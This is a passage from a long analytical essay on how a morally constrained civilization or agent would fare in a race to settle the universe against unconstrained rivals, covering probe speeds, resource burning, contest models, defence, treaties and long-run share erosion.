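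| Speed penalty ε | Sky divided by agreement | First arrival, territory blocks the way | First arrival, ships can fly through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 50% | 50% | 49.9% |
| One billionth | 50% | 50% | 2.8% |
| One millionth | 50% | 49% | Almost nothing |
| 0.01% | 50% | 38% | Almost nothing |
| 0.1% | 49.9% | 14% | Almost nothing |
| 1% | 48.5% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

If ships cannot cross another civilization's territory, a penalty of about 0.045 percent reduces the share to 25 percent. That is roughly a million times the penalty that has the same effect when ships can pass through. Space is nearly empty, and a ship moving at almost the speed of light would be hard to stop, so civilizations are probably less able to block each other than yeast is. An agreement on free passage could therefore harm a slower civilization more than a considerable loss of speed would.

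### When one side is richer

Sandberg worked out how fast a civilization could send its probes if energy were the only limit. A group has a certain mass to spend. It makes a fraction f of this mass into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. Let γ be a moving probe's total energy divided by its energy at rest. The launch has to supply γ − 1 times the probes' rest energy, and the fuel provides (1 − f)/f times that amount. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, and relativity then gives the speed:

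v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. A group that makes half its mass into probes can send them at 87 percent of light speed. If it uses a tenth of its mass for probes, they travel at 99.5 percent, and if it uses a hundredth, at 99.995 percent. It can have many slow probes or a few fast ones.

Near the speed of light, a large difference in resources makes only a small difference in speed. Suppose a constrained civilization leaves a tenth of its matter unused because living things depend on it, and otherwise sends the same probes as its rival. Its probes are 0.12 percent slower if the rival makes a tenth of its mass into probes, and about 0.001 percent slower if the rival uses a hundredth. If ships cannot pass through a rival's territory, the smaller penalty would leave the constrained side with about 45 percent of the reachable universe. If they can, either penalty leaves the constrained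 side with almost nothing.

Sandberg then considered two groups that start from the same place at the same time, and assumed that nobody can seize a system once another group has claimed it. If each group can see the other's plans, the richer one takes everything. It sends equally heavy probes to the same destinations and uses its extra mass to make them faster. If the poorer group turns half its mass into probes and the richer one has 1 percent more mass, the richer group's probes reach a galaxy a billion light-years away nearly 4 million years earlier, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

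If the richer group won every galaxy, a slight handicap during the earlier growth of the two economies would lead to a total loss. A constrained agent that began the race with 48 percent of the solar system's resources would win no galaxies. With 52 percent, it would win all of them, provided that its principles did not slow its probes.

The poorer group's best chance is to hide its plans and concentrate on fewer targets. Suppose the richer group spends 27 percent of its mass sending probes to every galaxy at 96 percent of light speed. A group with two thirds as much mass could send equally heavy probes to a tenth of the galaxies at 99.9 percent. If the richer group found out in time, it could shift resources to those galaxies and win them, though it might have to leave others until later. Sandberg therefore expects secrecy and random choices of target to matter a great deal.

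The richer group can also lose by making a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group races straight to a destination 200 light-years away at 83 percent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A second group can manage only 55 percent, and would take 361 years if it went directly. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch faster probes, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources. The first group could have settled the nearby stars too, and faster. A constrained civilization that was unwilling to mine its surroundings could not catch up this way.

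### Common top speeds and head starts

Extra resources stop helping once neither side can go any faster. Sandberg discusses several obstacles to higher speeds besides energy. A probe that has to brake on arrival must carry the fuel to do so, and at γ = 10 even a perfect rocket must start braking with about 20 times the mass of its payload. At such speeds a grain of dust hits with the energy of a bomb, and the thin gas between the stars hits the probe as a beam of radiation. At about 99.7 percent of light speed, this radiation would heat a one-metre cube-shaped probe to the melting point of iron. A long, thin probe could reach about 99.995 percent before getting that hot.

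Reaching such a limit takes few resources compared with what there is to win, so both groups might reach it. Each contest then depends on whose probe survives the journey and happens to arrive first. Sandberg compares extra probes to lottery tickets, because the richer group can send more but the poorer one still has a chance. If a group's chance of winning were proportional to the number of probes it sent, a group with 48 percent of the resources would expect about 48 percent of the galaxies, instead of none.

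But the top speeds have to be almost exactly equal. If two probes travel at about 99.995 percent of light speed and one has a γ that is 1 percent higher, their speeds differ by about one part in a million. Over 10 billion light-years, the slower probe arrives about ten thousand years after the faster one. A shared technology or a sharp physical limit would make the race fair, but it might not be fair if two separate engineering programmes merely came close to the same limit.

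When speeds are equal, a head start can decide the whole race. Suppose two civilizations 10 light-years apart both travel at nearly the speed of light. If the constrained one leaves a year late, it arrives first in 45 percent of the sky instead of 50. If it leaves five years late, its share is 25 percent, and after ten years the rival has already reached its home. Blocking the rival does not help, because at equal speeds the rival's direct route to any place it would reach first never crosses territory that the constrained side reached first. By spending a year on reflection, the constrained side loses one part in 5 billion of the galaxies if nobody else wants them, but a tenth of what it would have had if this neighbour does. If two groups start from the same planet, the one that leaves first arrives first everywhere.

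A head start also protects a poorer group from a richer one, up to a distance that depends on how fast both travel. If the two groups' resources differ by 1 percent and the poorer one starts a thousand years earlier, it keeps everything within about 265,000 light-years when it turns half its mass into probes. That includes the whole Milky Way but very little else. The distance rises to 10 million light-years if it turns a tenth of its mass into probes, and to a billion if it uses a hundredth, because the richer group's extra energy then adds so little speed.

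Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the ships faster. A later ship overtakes an earlier one if it saves more time in transit than it lost by waiting. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might therefore wait until their technology can no longer improve, then all launch together. The richer group would win that race, so the poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret. A constrained agent that refuses to deceive its rival would have to give up that option, which may be its only chance of winning anything.

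## Deciding whether the race uses up what it wins

A civilization could win half of the reachable universe and still end up with little if it and its rival strip most galaxies for fuel while expanding. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) argued that competition would drive settlers to spend nearly everything they could on expanding further. Writers still disagree about how much this would waste and whether a side that holds back would lose its share.

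### Seeds and oases

Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A probe, which he calls a seed, lands at an empty oasis and builds a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis ahead of the frontier, so the first seed to land keeps it. Seeds fail more often the farther they fly. The average number that survive to found new colonies is the colony's resources divided by the resources needed per seed, then divided by the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive.

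At the front of the expansion, this average falls to one. If it were higher, some colonies could give up part of their surplus for extra speed and become the new front.

Suppose a colony needs a century to build its launching equipment and can then send a million seeds at nearly the speed of light. Half of the seeds still in flight fail every 5 light-years. If the seeds fly 50 light-years, about a thousand survive, and the front advances 50 light-years every 150 years, or a third of light speed. If they fly 100 light-years, only about one survives, but the front advances at half of light speed. The longer hop wins the race, although it uses a colony's whole output to place a single seed.

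Some moral constraints would greatly slow a civilization in such a race. A seed might carry a mind, or the plans for many minds. A civilization that refused to send minds on journeys with less than an even chance of survival could travel only 5 light-years at a time, and it would advance at less than a tenth of its rival's speed. It could avoid most of this slowdown if seeds without conscious passengers worked equally well.

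### What the model needs

Selection works only if settlers differ, pass their character on to their descendants, and go through many generations. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it in hops of 100 light-years would take about a thousand generations. If a group left 1 percent fewer descendants at the front in each generation, its odds would fall to about 0.00004 of their starting value. The same group's odds would fall by only 2 percent if seeds could cross the galaxy in two hops.

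In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light-years in one voyage. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that everyone has nearly the same technology, and that neighbouring colonies gain little by pooling their resources. He gives these assumptions together at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

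The race also requires weak central control. While the economy near Earth is growing quickly, later, richer expeditions can overrun a group that breaks the rules. Once growth slows, settlers near the front can outrun any punishment. A government that kept all settlers alike for a million years could prevent the race, but it would have to be in place before the first groups moved beyond its reach.

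### Those who stay behind

Colonies at the front grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds leave. Hanson expects that if everyone behind the front did the same, most oases there would contain only failed seeds, abandoned colonies and whatever was too slow to exploit. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the tree trunks. Even on these assumptions, the race uses up only the resources that colonies can extract quickly.

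Hanson also expects some settlers to stay. A colony that launches its seeds may have a little capital left over, and the people or machines that remain can stop expanding, develop the oasis and repopulate abandoned neighbours. Competition at the front selects only weakly against staying, because it diverts so little from expansion. Since Hanson assumes that conquest uses more resources than it gains, the first settlers to stay determine who holds the region long afterwards.

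A group's share of a region then depends on its fraction of the colonies at the front, multiplied by the fraction of those colonies where it leaves settlers. Suppose a constrained group has 10 percent of the front and leaves settlers everywhere, while its rivals have 90 percent and leave settlers at one colony in a hundred. The constrained group gets 92 percent of the occupied oases. But leaving settlers must divert very little from the front, because the loss compounds. If the group's numbers there fall by one part in a million per generation, it loses 0.1 percent of them over a thousand generations and nearly two thirds over a million.

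### When burning stops being worthwhile

Shulman accepted that both of his civilizations, the Locusts and the Eudaimonians, might use up a lot of resources early in the race. Locust colonies that had fallen behind would try almost anything to catch up. They might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of reaching the front, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that could help the leaders go very slightly faster. The Eudaimonians would copy any such project that gained more than it used up.

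Fewer projects pass that test as the reachable universe fills. Each new colony has fewer possible descendants than the last, and a colony in the farthest reachable galaxy has none. Shulman concluded that the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they settled, and would cut back on burning well before they reached them.

Geometry strengthens his reply. Half the volume of a sphere lies beyond 79 percent of its radius, so even if the racers burned every galaxy out to that distance, half of all the galaxies would still lie ahead. At 95 percent of the radius, only 14 percent of the galaxies remain ahead, so settlers there have little reason to burn much to reach them. His reply works only if settlers can behave like Locusts for billions of years and then stop.

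### Dai and Greenblatt

Wei Dai used Hanson's paper to argue against the strategy-stealing assumption. The copying proof behind that assumption works only if the prize has a fixed size. Dai thought settling space was more like overfishing, in which each side can take more by destroying part of the shared resource.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that burning more resources would win a larger share. He thought a civilization could send an enormous number of probes at close to top speed using a very small fraction of its resources, though he said he had not studied the question seriously.

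Dai first replied that the energy a probe needs rises without limit as it approaches light speed, and that it must also carry fuel to brake. Another participant answered that extra speed eventually makes no meaningful difference. The arithmetic partly supports this. Going from 99.999 to 99.9999 percent of light speed takes about 3.2 times as much energy and saves 90,000 years over 10 billion light-years. Going from there to 99.99999 percent again takes about 3.2 times as much energy but saves only 9,000 years.

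A civilization can ignore a 9,000-year delay if it is racing only against the expansion of space, but if it has a rival, that delay can decide who owns a galaxy, unless random delays are larger.

Dai conceded that his argument about speed was inconclusive and then considered how a side could send more colony ships, or warships to escort them. He suggested that probes might have a range of only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, and that colonies might quickly turn stars into energy, for instance through the radiation from small black holes. If so, every newly settled galaxy would become a base for fighting over the next.

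One participant at first thought Hanson was probably right but, after looking into the question, put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the galaxy's resources at about 30 percent. The participant pointed out that Hanson never estimates the fraction lost. It could be less than a millionth if, for example, the racers use only the light that stars give off during the race.

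### A contest for one more galaxy

Dai's model of competition by numbers has two players, each of whom owns half of one galaxy. They compete for a second galaxy by burning part of what they own. If they burn amounts a and b, measured in galaxies, the first player wins a fraction a/(a + b) of the second galaxy and ends with

1/2 − a + a/(a + b).

Burning slightly more adds b/(a + b)² to the first player's winnings per unit burned, so the player gains by burning more until this falls to 1. The players are in the same position, so each burns a quarter of a galaxy. Each wins half of the second galaxy and ends with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy, each would have ended with a whole galaxy.

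Suppose a scruple makes the constrained player use 10 percent more resources for the same effort. In equilibrium, that player exerts 1/1.1 times as much effort as its rival and wins 1/2.1 of the second galaxy, or 47.6 percent. Each player still uses up almost exactly a quarter of a galaxy. The constrained player ends with 48 percent of what remains.

A rival that values only expansion burns its whole half. The constrained player, with no handicap this time, ends up with the most if it burns about 0.21 of a galaxy. It then wins 29 percent of the second galaxy and has 0.59 of a galaxy left, which is 45 percent of all that remains. It could keep its share at 50 percent by burning everything too, but it would then have only half a galaxy. A player that wants to use its resources should therefore hold back, though perhaps not if it expects another fight.

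The waste grows with more rounds. If two ordinary players fight over ten new galaxies one after another, each burns a quarter of a galaxy every time, and 6 of the original 11 galaxies remain. If one player is a Locust that stakes everything each time, and the other considers only the current contest, 1.6 galaxies remain, because the Locust has used up nearly every galaxy it won in fighting for the next. The constrained player has 0.62 of a galaxy, or 38 percent of what remains.

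Extra rivals also use up more of the prize, and they can turn a handicap that hardly matters against one opponent into one that excludes an agent altogether. Ten equal players who compete for one galaxy use up 90 percent of a galaxy between them. If one of the ten has to spend 10 percent more resources for the same effort, its winnings fall from 10 percent of the prize to 2 percent. Against eleven unconstrained rivals, it does best to stay out, because their competition has lowered the return on effort until it only matches the resources the handicapped player would use up.

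### When a small edge takes everything

Dai's rule divides the galaxy in proportion to effort. In a race between fleets of slightly different speeds, the player who makes the larger effort might instead take the whole galaxy. Two equal players who choose in secret would then each burn everything they own, and the winner would gain only enough to replace the galaxy they had burned.

A 10 percent difference in cost changes this contest far more than it changes Dai's. The constrained player can now produce at most 0.455 units of effort from its half galaxy, and the rival can always produce more. In equilibrium, both players choose their spending at random so that the other cannot predict it. The constrained player spends nothing 55 percent of the time and wins the galaxy only 11 percent of the time. On average, it ends with the half galaxy it started with, while the rival ends with slightly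 more than a whole one.

| Rule for the second galaxy | Constrained player's average winnings | Galaxies burned by both | Constrained player's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, equal costs | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Proportional, effort 10% dearer | 47.6% | 0.50 | 48% |
| Proportional, rival burns everything | 29% | 0.71 | 45% |
| Larger effort takes all, equal costs | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
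| Larger effort takes all, effort 10% dearer | 11% | 0.45 | 32% |

When whoever uses more resources wins the whole prize, evenly matched players use up the most, because neither has a reason to give up. If the rival can also see how much the constrained player uses before responding, the constrained player cannot win and should use nothing. The rival then takes the second galaxy using almost no resources, and the constrained player is left with a quarter of the total.

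An agreement would avoid the waste, and Greenblatt expected agreements to be fairly easy because he thought strongly Locust-like values were unlikely. Dai replied that only some parties can credibly threaten to burn everything. He had earlier described a game in which two players have an even chance of winning unless one presses a button, which gives the presser a 60 percent chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. The first player values its own victory at 3 and the other's at 2, while the second values only its own victory, at 3.

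If the first player passes, the second will press the button, because a 60 percent chance is better than an even one. The first player can therefore expect 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing the button itself and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. Nobody burns any resources, but the player that cares about the outcome whoever wins ends up with none of them. A constrained agent could be in the same position if it would rather its rival owned the galaxies than nobody did.

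### Hop length, top speed and harvest time

The players in Dai's model stake one galaxy to win one galaxy, which is reasonable if settlers can reach each galaxy only from its neighbours. If probes can fly from the home galaxy to every other reachable galaxy, the two sides together stake one galaxy to win 20 billion. Under the same proportional rule, each side would use up all its resources, but together they would waste only one part in 20 billion of the prize. A side that needed 10 percent more resources for the same effort would still win 47.6 percent.

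But a side that refused to burn more than a hundredth of its half, perhaps to spare inhabited worlds, would win only 1 percent of the galaxies, even though the race would waste almost nothing overall.

Resources appear sufficient for very long flights. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at 96 percent of light speed towards each star in the reachable universe. It is much less certain that a machine could still work after billions of years in flight. Probes might also collect gas and dust on the way and copy themselves without stopping. A single long flight could then contain many generations, and selection for speed could start again.

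If there were a top speed that both sides could reach with little energy, the contest would be roughly proportional, because extra energy could then only add probes. This would protect the constrained side's share but wouldn't prevent waste. Sandberg notes that groups at top speed could rationally spend any amount on additional probes.

Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion would use a very small part of the space a civilization could reach. The solar system alone could supply the energy to launch the probes at 87 percent of light speed. He also considers probes moving so fast that their energy is 100 million times their energy at rest. At about that point, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang starts to create new particles when it hits the probe. To launch these faster probes, a civilization would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as the one it needs for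 87 percent of light speed.

How much a colony can burn also depends on how quickly it can extract energy from a star. In a million years, the Sun gives off about one ten-thousandth of the light it will produce in its lifetime, which is less than a ten-millionth of the energy in its mass. Colonies at the front cannot wait that long. A colony that stopped for a thousand years and captured all its star's light would use about one part in 15 billion of the star's mass-energy. To burn the whole star in that time, it would have to release energy 15 billion times faster than the Sun does, which is roughly the output of an entire galaxy. Small black holes might make this possible in principle, but the colony's equipment would have to withstand that much power.

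If colonies cannot harvest stars at something like that rate, the race will leave nearly all of the stars' mass unspent, however much the racers are willing to burn. Slow harvesting protects that mass better than an agreement in one respect, because it also restrains the Locusts. It does not protect the constrained side's share if a slight advantage in speed or spending still wins whole galaxies.

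The winners may still use their stars badly. Sandberg cites an argument that resources are worth most in the far future, and that using them too early could make them worth 10³⁰ times less. One reason is that a colder universe allows more computation for the same energy. A civilization that used up its stars at once for fear of losing them could waste far more than it had burned in winning them.

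## Judging whether shares stay fixed after expansion ends

Total growth stops at saturation, but an agent's share can keep falling afterwards. In a vessel full of microbes, for example, one strain can die out while the total population stays the same.

### Competition in a full vessel

Microbiologists often grow bacteria in a vessel with a steady inflow of food and an equal outflow of used liquid. Once the vessel is full, the number of cells barely changes, because new cells only replace those the outflow carries away. Suppose the outflow removes 10 percent of the cells every hour, and the vessel starts with equal numbers of two strains that eat the same food, one of which always divides 1 percent faster. The ratio of slower to faster cells then falls by about 0.1 percent an hour. After about six months the slower strain makes up 1 percent of the cells, and it eventually disappears, which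 ecologists call competitive exclusion.

The slower strain's share declines according to the share equation, even though the total population isn't growing. Places open up every hour, and the faster strain fills slightly more than its share of them. If walls divided the vessel into sealed chambers, each with its own food and a single strain, the slower strain would keep its chambers as long as the food kept flowing. It could also survive in the open vessel if it could live on something the faster strain cannot eat.

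Whether shares stay fixed after expansion ends could depend on who resettles galaxies that fall empty. Suppose that accidents and collapses empty one galaxy in 100 million each year, and that anyone may resettle an empty galaxy. A constrained civilization starts with half of all galaxies and, relative to its size, resettles 1 percent fewer of the empty ones than its rival does. The ratio of its galaxies to its rival's then falls by one part in ten billion a year, which reduces its share to 27 percent after ten billion years. If each side instead always resettles its own empty galaxies, the constrained side's share stays at 50 percent, however slow it is.

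### How small the losses must be

Suppose the constrained agent loses a fraction h of its holdings each year beyond what its rival loses. After t years, it has exp(−ht) times what it would have had without the extra losses. To keep at least half of that amount, it needs ht to be no more than the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Over ten billion years, h must therefore be below about 7×10⁻¹¹, or one part in 14 billion a year. At first, a civilization with ten billion galaxies could lose only about two extra galaxies every three years.

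| Period | Highest h that leaves half | Highest h that leaves nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 7×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million years | 7×10⁻⁷ | 1×10⁻⁷ |
| 10 billion years | 7×10⁻¹¹ | 1×10⁻¹¹ |
| 100 trillion years, roughly when the last stars burn out | 7×10⁻¹⁵ | 1×10⁻¹⁵ |

Nothing in human history has come close to being this secure. Even a country that lost only a thousandth of its land each century would be losing it about 140,000 times too fast to keep half for ten billion years.

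The requirement is easier to meet if losses become rarer. Suppose h starts at one in ten million and halves every million years as the agent improves its defences. The agent then never loses more than about 13 percent. Cosmic expansion also helps. On Ord's figures, attackers from other groups of galaxies will be unable to reach ours after about 150 billion years, though neighbours within our group could still attack each other.

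The constrained agent's average share falls only if it loses more than the other side does. Suppose each side's chance of gaining an empty galaxy equals its current share. The constrained agent is then as likely to gain a galaxy as to lose one, and its expected share stays at 50 percent forever. Its actual share moves at random, and it moves less when there are more separate contests. If each of 20 billion galaxies falls vacant about 100 times, independently of the others, the share typically moves by only 0.005 percentage points. If the galaxies are instead grouped into 1,000 blocs that are each lost and won as a unit, it typically moves by about 21 points. With ten blocs, one side almost certainly ends up with everything, and the other cannot recover because its chance of gaining a galaxy is then zero.

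Such drift doesn't hurt an agent that cares only about its average share, but an agent that strongly wants to avoid losing everything should divide its holdings into parts that are unlikely to be lost at the same time.

### Why first owners might be safe

Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed settlement can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need for a good chance of taking it. The invader has to send its forces across interstellar space, while the defender can draw on a whole local economy. He expects the defender's advantage to hold even against very patient invaders, so the first settlers could keep a system indefinitely. He assumes this advantage rather than deriving it from the physics of weapons. He also leaves open whether some kinds of settler would eventually gain on others once a region was full.

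The premise can be expressed as a ratio k, the amount an attacker must spend to overcome one unit of defence. An owner who spends 1/k of a system's value on defending it makes conquest unprofitable. If k is 100, that is 1 percent. Locusts might attack at a loss because they value conquest for its own sake, but they would soon exhaust themselves. If the owner spends 10 percent with the same k, the attacker uses up ten systems' worth of resources for each system it takes. An attacker that started with holdings equal to the owner's could take at most a tenth of the owner's systems by spending everything it had.

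Sandberg gives a different reason to expect secure holdings. A civilization that can convert matter into energy can also waste that energy, so an owner facing defeat could destroy a system before the invader got any use from it. If an invasion uses resources worth 20 percent of the system's value, the invader gains on average only when the owner has more than a 20 percent chance of failing to destroy the system in time.

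Threats of destruction already protect some weak states. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its political influence is much more than a twentieth of South Korea's, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. North Korea threatens other people's property, whereas Sandberg's owner threatens to destroy its own. The one exception Sandberg allows for is an invader with some goal other than resources, which might be content to see the system destroyed.

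A constrained agent may also be unable to make the threat credibly, because destroying an inhabited system would kill its people and the agent refuses to do that. The rival then needs only to win the battle. Uninhabited systems would be easier to protect with this threat, so the agent might put its people in a few heavily defended places and leave the rest of its territory empty.

In a reply to Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt put the chance that space combat favours defence at about 80 percent. He reasoned that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first can hold what they find by using a small fraction of it for defence. He concluded that letting Locusts compete without restraint might lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. This estimate treats the other 20 percent of cases as nearly total losses.

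If strong defence prevails, the distribution of star systems at the end of settlement could last indefinitely, according to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. Owners might later trade or give away some systems, but the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on the original one.

On Greenblatt's numbers, an agent with 48 percent at saturation has an expected long-run share of about 38 percent. The agent would probably keep the whole 48 percent but might lose nearly all of it, so 38 percent is not itself a likely outcome. Averaging the loss rate h is even more misleading. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that h is zero and a 20 percent chance that it is one in a million. The average rate is two in ten million, which would leave the agent with almost nothing after ten billion years, even though it has an 80 percent chance of losing nothing.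 The share therefore has to be calculated separately for each case before averaging.

### How defence might fail

Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him confidently that war in space favours the defender. If it does not, an agent might need a huge arsenal just to keep what it has, and Locusts that enjoy building weapons would refuse any agreement to limit arsenals.

An arms race can use up a large share of resources even if no territory changes hands. If k is only 2, the owner has to spend half of everything it holds to make conquest unprofitable. A constrained agent that is known never to attack has a further disadvantage, because its rival can leave their common border undefended. If k is 10, the constrained agent spends 10 percent of its resources on defence while the rival spends nothing. With equal territory, the constrained agent then has 47 percent of the resources the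 two have left for other purposes. The gap closes if the rival has to guard against a third party anyway.

Greenblatt himself raised the problem of soft targets. The most efficient structures in space may be enormous and too slow to dodge a weapon. Their owner would have to devote many resources to protecting them or build something smaller and less productive. Counting only the resources that go into weapons could therefore make defence look much easier than it is, because it leaves out the lost output.

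Long-range weapons might also require few resources. Hanson thought they would probably let an attacker destroy a settlement but not acquire its resources. Using them would help a rival that wants to be ahead of its neighbours, but not one that only wants more resources. If a rival destroys half of an equal neighbour's systems, the neighbour's share of what is left falls from 50 to 33 percent, although the rival owns no more than before.

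The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. Some physical theories allow empty space to fall into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Greenblatt guessed, from what well-informed people had told him, that there is about a 40 percent chance that a sufficiently advanced agent could trigger it. He does not count this as a failure of defence, because the attacker gains no resources. The discussion of *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* includes it as an exception to the view that agents compete mostly for a fixed total.

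If vacuum decay is possible, safety depends on every group able to cause it choosing not to. Suppose 1,000 independent groups have the means. For an even chance that none of them uses it in ten billion years, each group's yearly probability of using it must be below 7×10⁻¹⁴. Galaxies that cosmic expansion had already carried out of reach would survive, but everyone nearer would lose equally, so the constrained agent's share would hardly matter. Even before any decay occurred, a rival willing to threaten it might be able to extort territory from anyone unwilling to do so.

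### Agreements about property

An agreement on who owns what, such as a division of the sky before launch, could protect a constrained agent even if defence is weak. Assadi explains why such agreements are hard to keep. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the stronger country 60 percent of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger still, and nothing would prevent it from demanding more.

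The demands need not go on forever. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its holdings, a split of 60 to 40 matches the balance of power and can last. If larger holdings bring a more than proportional advantage, the weaker side keeps losing ground. For example, if the odds of victory equal the ratio of the two sides' holdings raised to the power 1.2, and the sides repeatedly renegotiate their shares to match those odds, the weaker side's share falls from 40 percent to 27 percent after five rounds and to less than 8 percent after ten. If the power is 0.8, the smaller side is harder to beat than its size would suggest, and its share rises from 40 percent to 49 percent after ten rounds.

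Assadi discusses the argument that greater wealth might reduce the temptation to fight, because people who already have plenty gain little satisfaction from taking more. Someone with logarithmic utility would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved her wealth, even though it would raise her wealth by a quarter on average. A civilization that valued its billionth galaxy as much as its first would accept the same gamble. Assadi notes that the argument relies on a fact about present-day human psychology that may not last.

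He also considers ways to make promises more binding. Each side could deposit money that it forfeits if it breaks the treaty, or the two could jointly build robots to enforce it. A deposit works only if it is worth more than the gain from cheating, and it is hard to imagine who could hold a deposit worth a billion galaxies. The robots might be sabotaged. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote honest-looking software for a nuclear disarmament inspection, with a trick hidden in the code. The winning program changed how much of the measurement data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used this to dismantle fakes and keep its real weapons.

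Advanced AI systems might guard a treaty better than human institutions do. Assadi, who cites work by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, points out that such systems need not age or die, that their owners could copy them, and that digital error correction could preserve complicated instructions. If a system's goals changed, someone could restore an earlier version.

The system that enforces each side's share would have to travel with the settlers. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over very large distances, so bad rules or no rules could lead to enormous waste once groups lose contact. A court near Earth could not stop a theft in a galaxy a billion light-years away, but both sides could send copies of the same system on their first ships.

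An agreement might not have to last as long as the property it protects. Suppose new settlements are vulnerable for a million years, after which their owners can defend them with few resources. If the agreement has a one in ten million chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 90 percent chance of surviving that period. If defence never becomes that easy, the same agreement will almost certainly collapse within ten billion years. A treaty can therefore protect settlements while they are weak, until strong defence is possible.

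In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgment, but it implies that lasting arrangements could be made within a few generations and that much would still be undecided afterward.

### Taxes and repeated conflict

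A majority can also correct a drift in shares after it begins, by taxing whoever is gaining. Suppose the constrained agent loses a fraction h of its holdings to its rival each year. Without a tax, its share falls to zero. If a tax returns a fraction r of the rival's holdings each year, the constrained agent's share settles at r/(h + r), which is 50 percent if r equals h and 10 percent if r is a ninth of h.

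Even a weak tax therefore keeps the share above some minimum, provided that somebody can keep collecting it. The constrained side would need to set up the tax while it still had the power to, and the tax would have to survive after that side lost its majority.

*When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) gives a reason to expect conflict over shares even between patient parties. In its model, two players each own a share of a pie. In every round, each player either adds a fixed amount to the pie or tries to increase its share by a fixed number of percentage points. The attempt succeeds unless the other player also tries, in which case both shares stay the same.

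Suppose each contribution adds one unit to the pie, and a successful grab moves 1/64 of the pie. A player who owns half the pie gets half of every unit it adds. When the pie reaches 32 units, 1/64 of it is also half a unit, so beyond that size a player gains more by grabbing than by adding. Both players start to grab, neither gains anything, and the pie permanently stops growing.

The threat of punishment, which lets patient players sustain cooperation in many repeated games, fails here because a player who grabs first keeps the gain. The worst the other can do is grab too, which freezes the shares where they are. As the pie grows, a grab is worth more, while future cooperation adds the same amount as before. At some size, cooperation must end, and players who foresee this have less reason to cooperate just before it. Working backwards in this way, Delgado-Vega and Lee show that growth stops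 at the same size however patient the players are. The result also holds if the pie has a maximum size, as it does at saturation.

The stalemate itself does not hurt the constrained agent's share, and in this model a smaller owner even catches up. A player with 25 percent starts grabbing when the pie reaches about 16 units, because it receives only a quarter of each unit it adds. The larger owner keeps adding until the pie reaches about 32 units, and by then the two have equal shares.

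The model has no separate act of defence, since a player protects its share by trying to increase it. A player whose principles forbid this would lose 1/64 of the pie every round, so a half share would be gone in 32 rounds. If the player could block grabs without making any of its own, it would keep its full share at the stalemate while following a rule against aggression. It would still lose everything under a rule against any use of force.

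An agreement that makes grabbing harder helps both players. If a grab could move only 1/128 of the pie, growth would continue to about 64 units. Players already in a stalemate would both benefit, so a constrained agent doesn't need to appeal to its rival's conscience to get such a rule. After saturation there is no more growth to gain, and the rival's main reason to accept the rule is to save the resources that conflict would use, which is a much weaker reason if conflict uses few.

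### Futures that nobody chooses

In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. A world government, or separate states acting by agreement, could prevent this by banning practices that bring an advantage but have consequences nobody wants. Neither would be necessary if defence were strong enough for each state to ignore what its competitors did. The Andaman Islanders, for instance, could keep hunting and gathering as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them.

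Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if there were no world government, coordination failed and defence was not strong. If that is right, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three happen. Suppose someone puts the chance of no world government at 60 percent and, in that case, the chance of coordination failing at 50 percent. If Greenblatt's figure applies, there is then a 20 percent chance that defence is not strong either. Multiplying these gives at least a 6 percent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi does not recommend any particular numbers, and they are hard to choose because they depend on one another. For example, weapons that favour attack weaken each state's defences but also make it easier for one state to conquer the rest and form a world government.

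Permanence is a problem for each of them. Assadi notes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. Trying to make a government last longer also has risks. Carlsmith worries that the control needed to suppress harmful competition could become totalitarian or prevent people from learning and experimenting.

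### Constraints that fade from within

Competition can also change what the competitors value. A constrained group might keep all its territory while its members gradually give up the constraint. If a fraction u of those who still observe the constraint abandon it in each period, the fraction remaining after n periods is (1 − u)ⁿ. At 1 percent per generation, half still observe it after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years.

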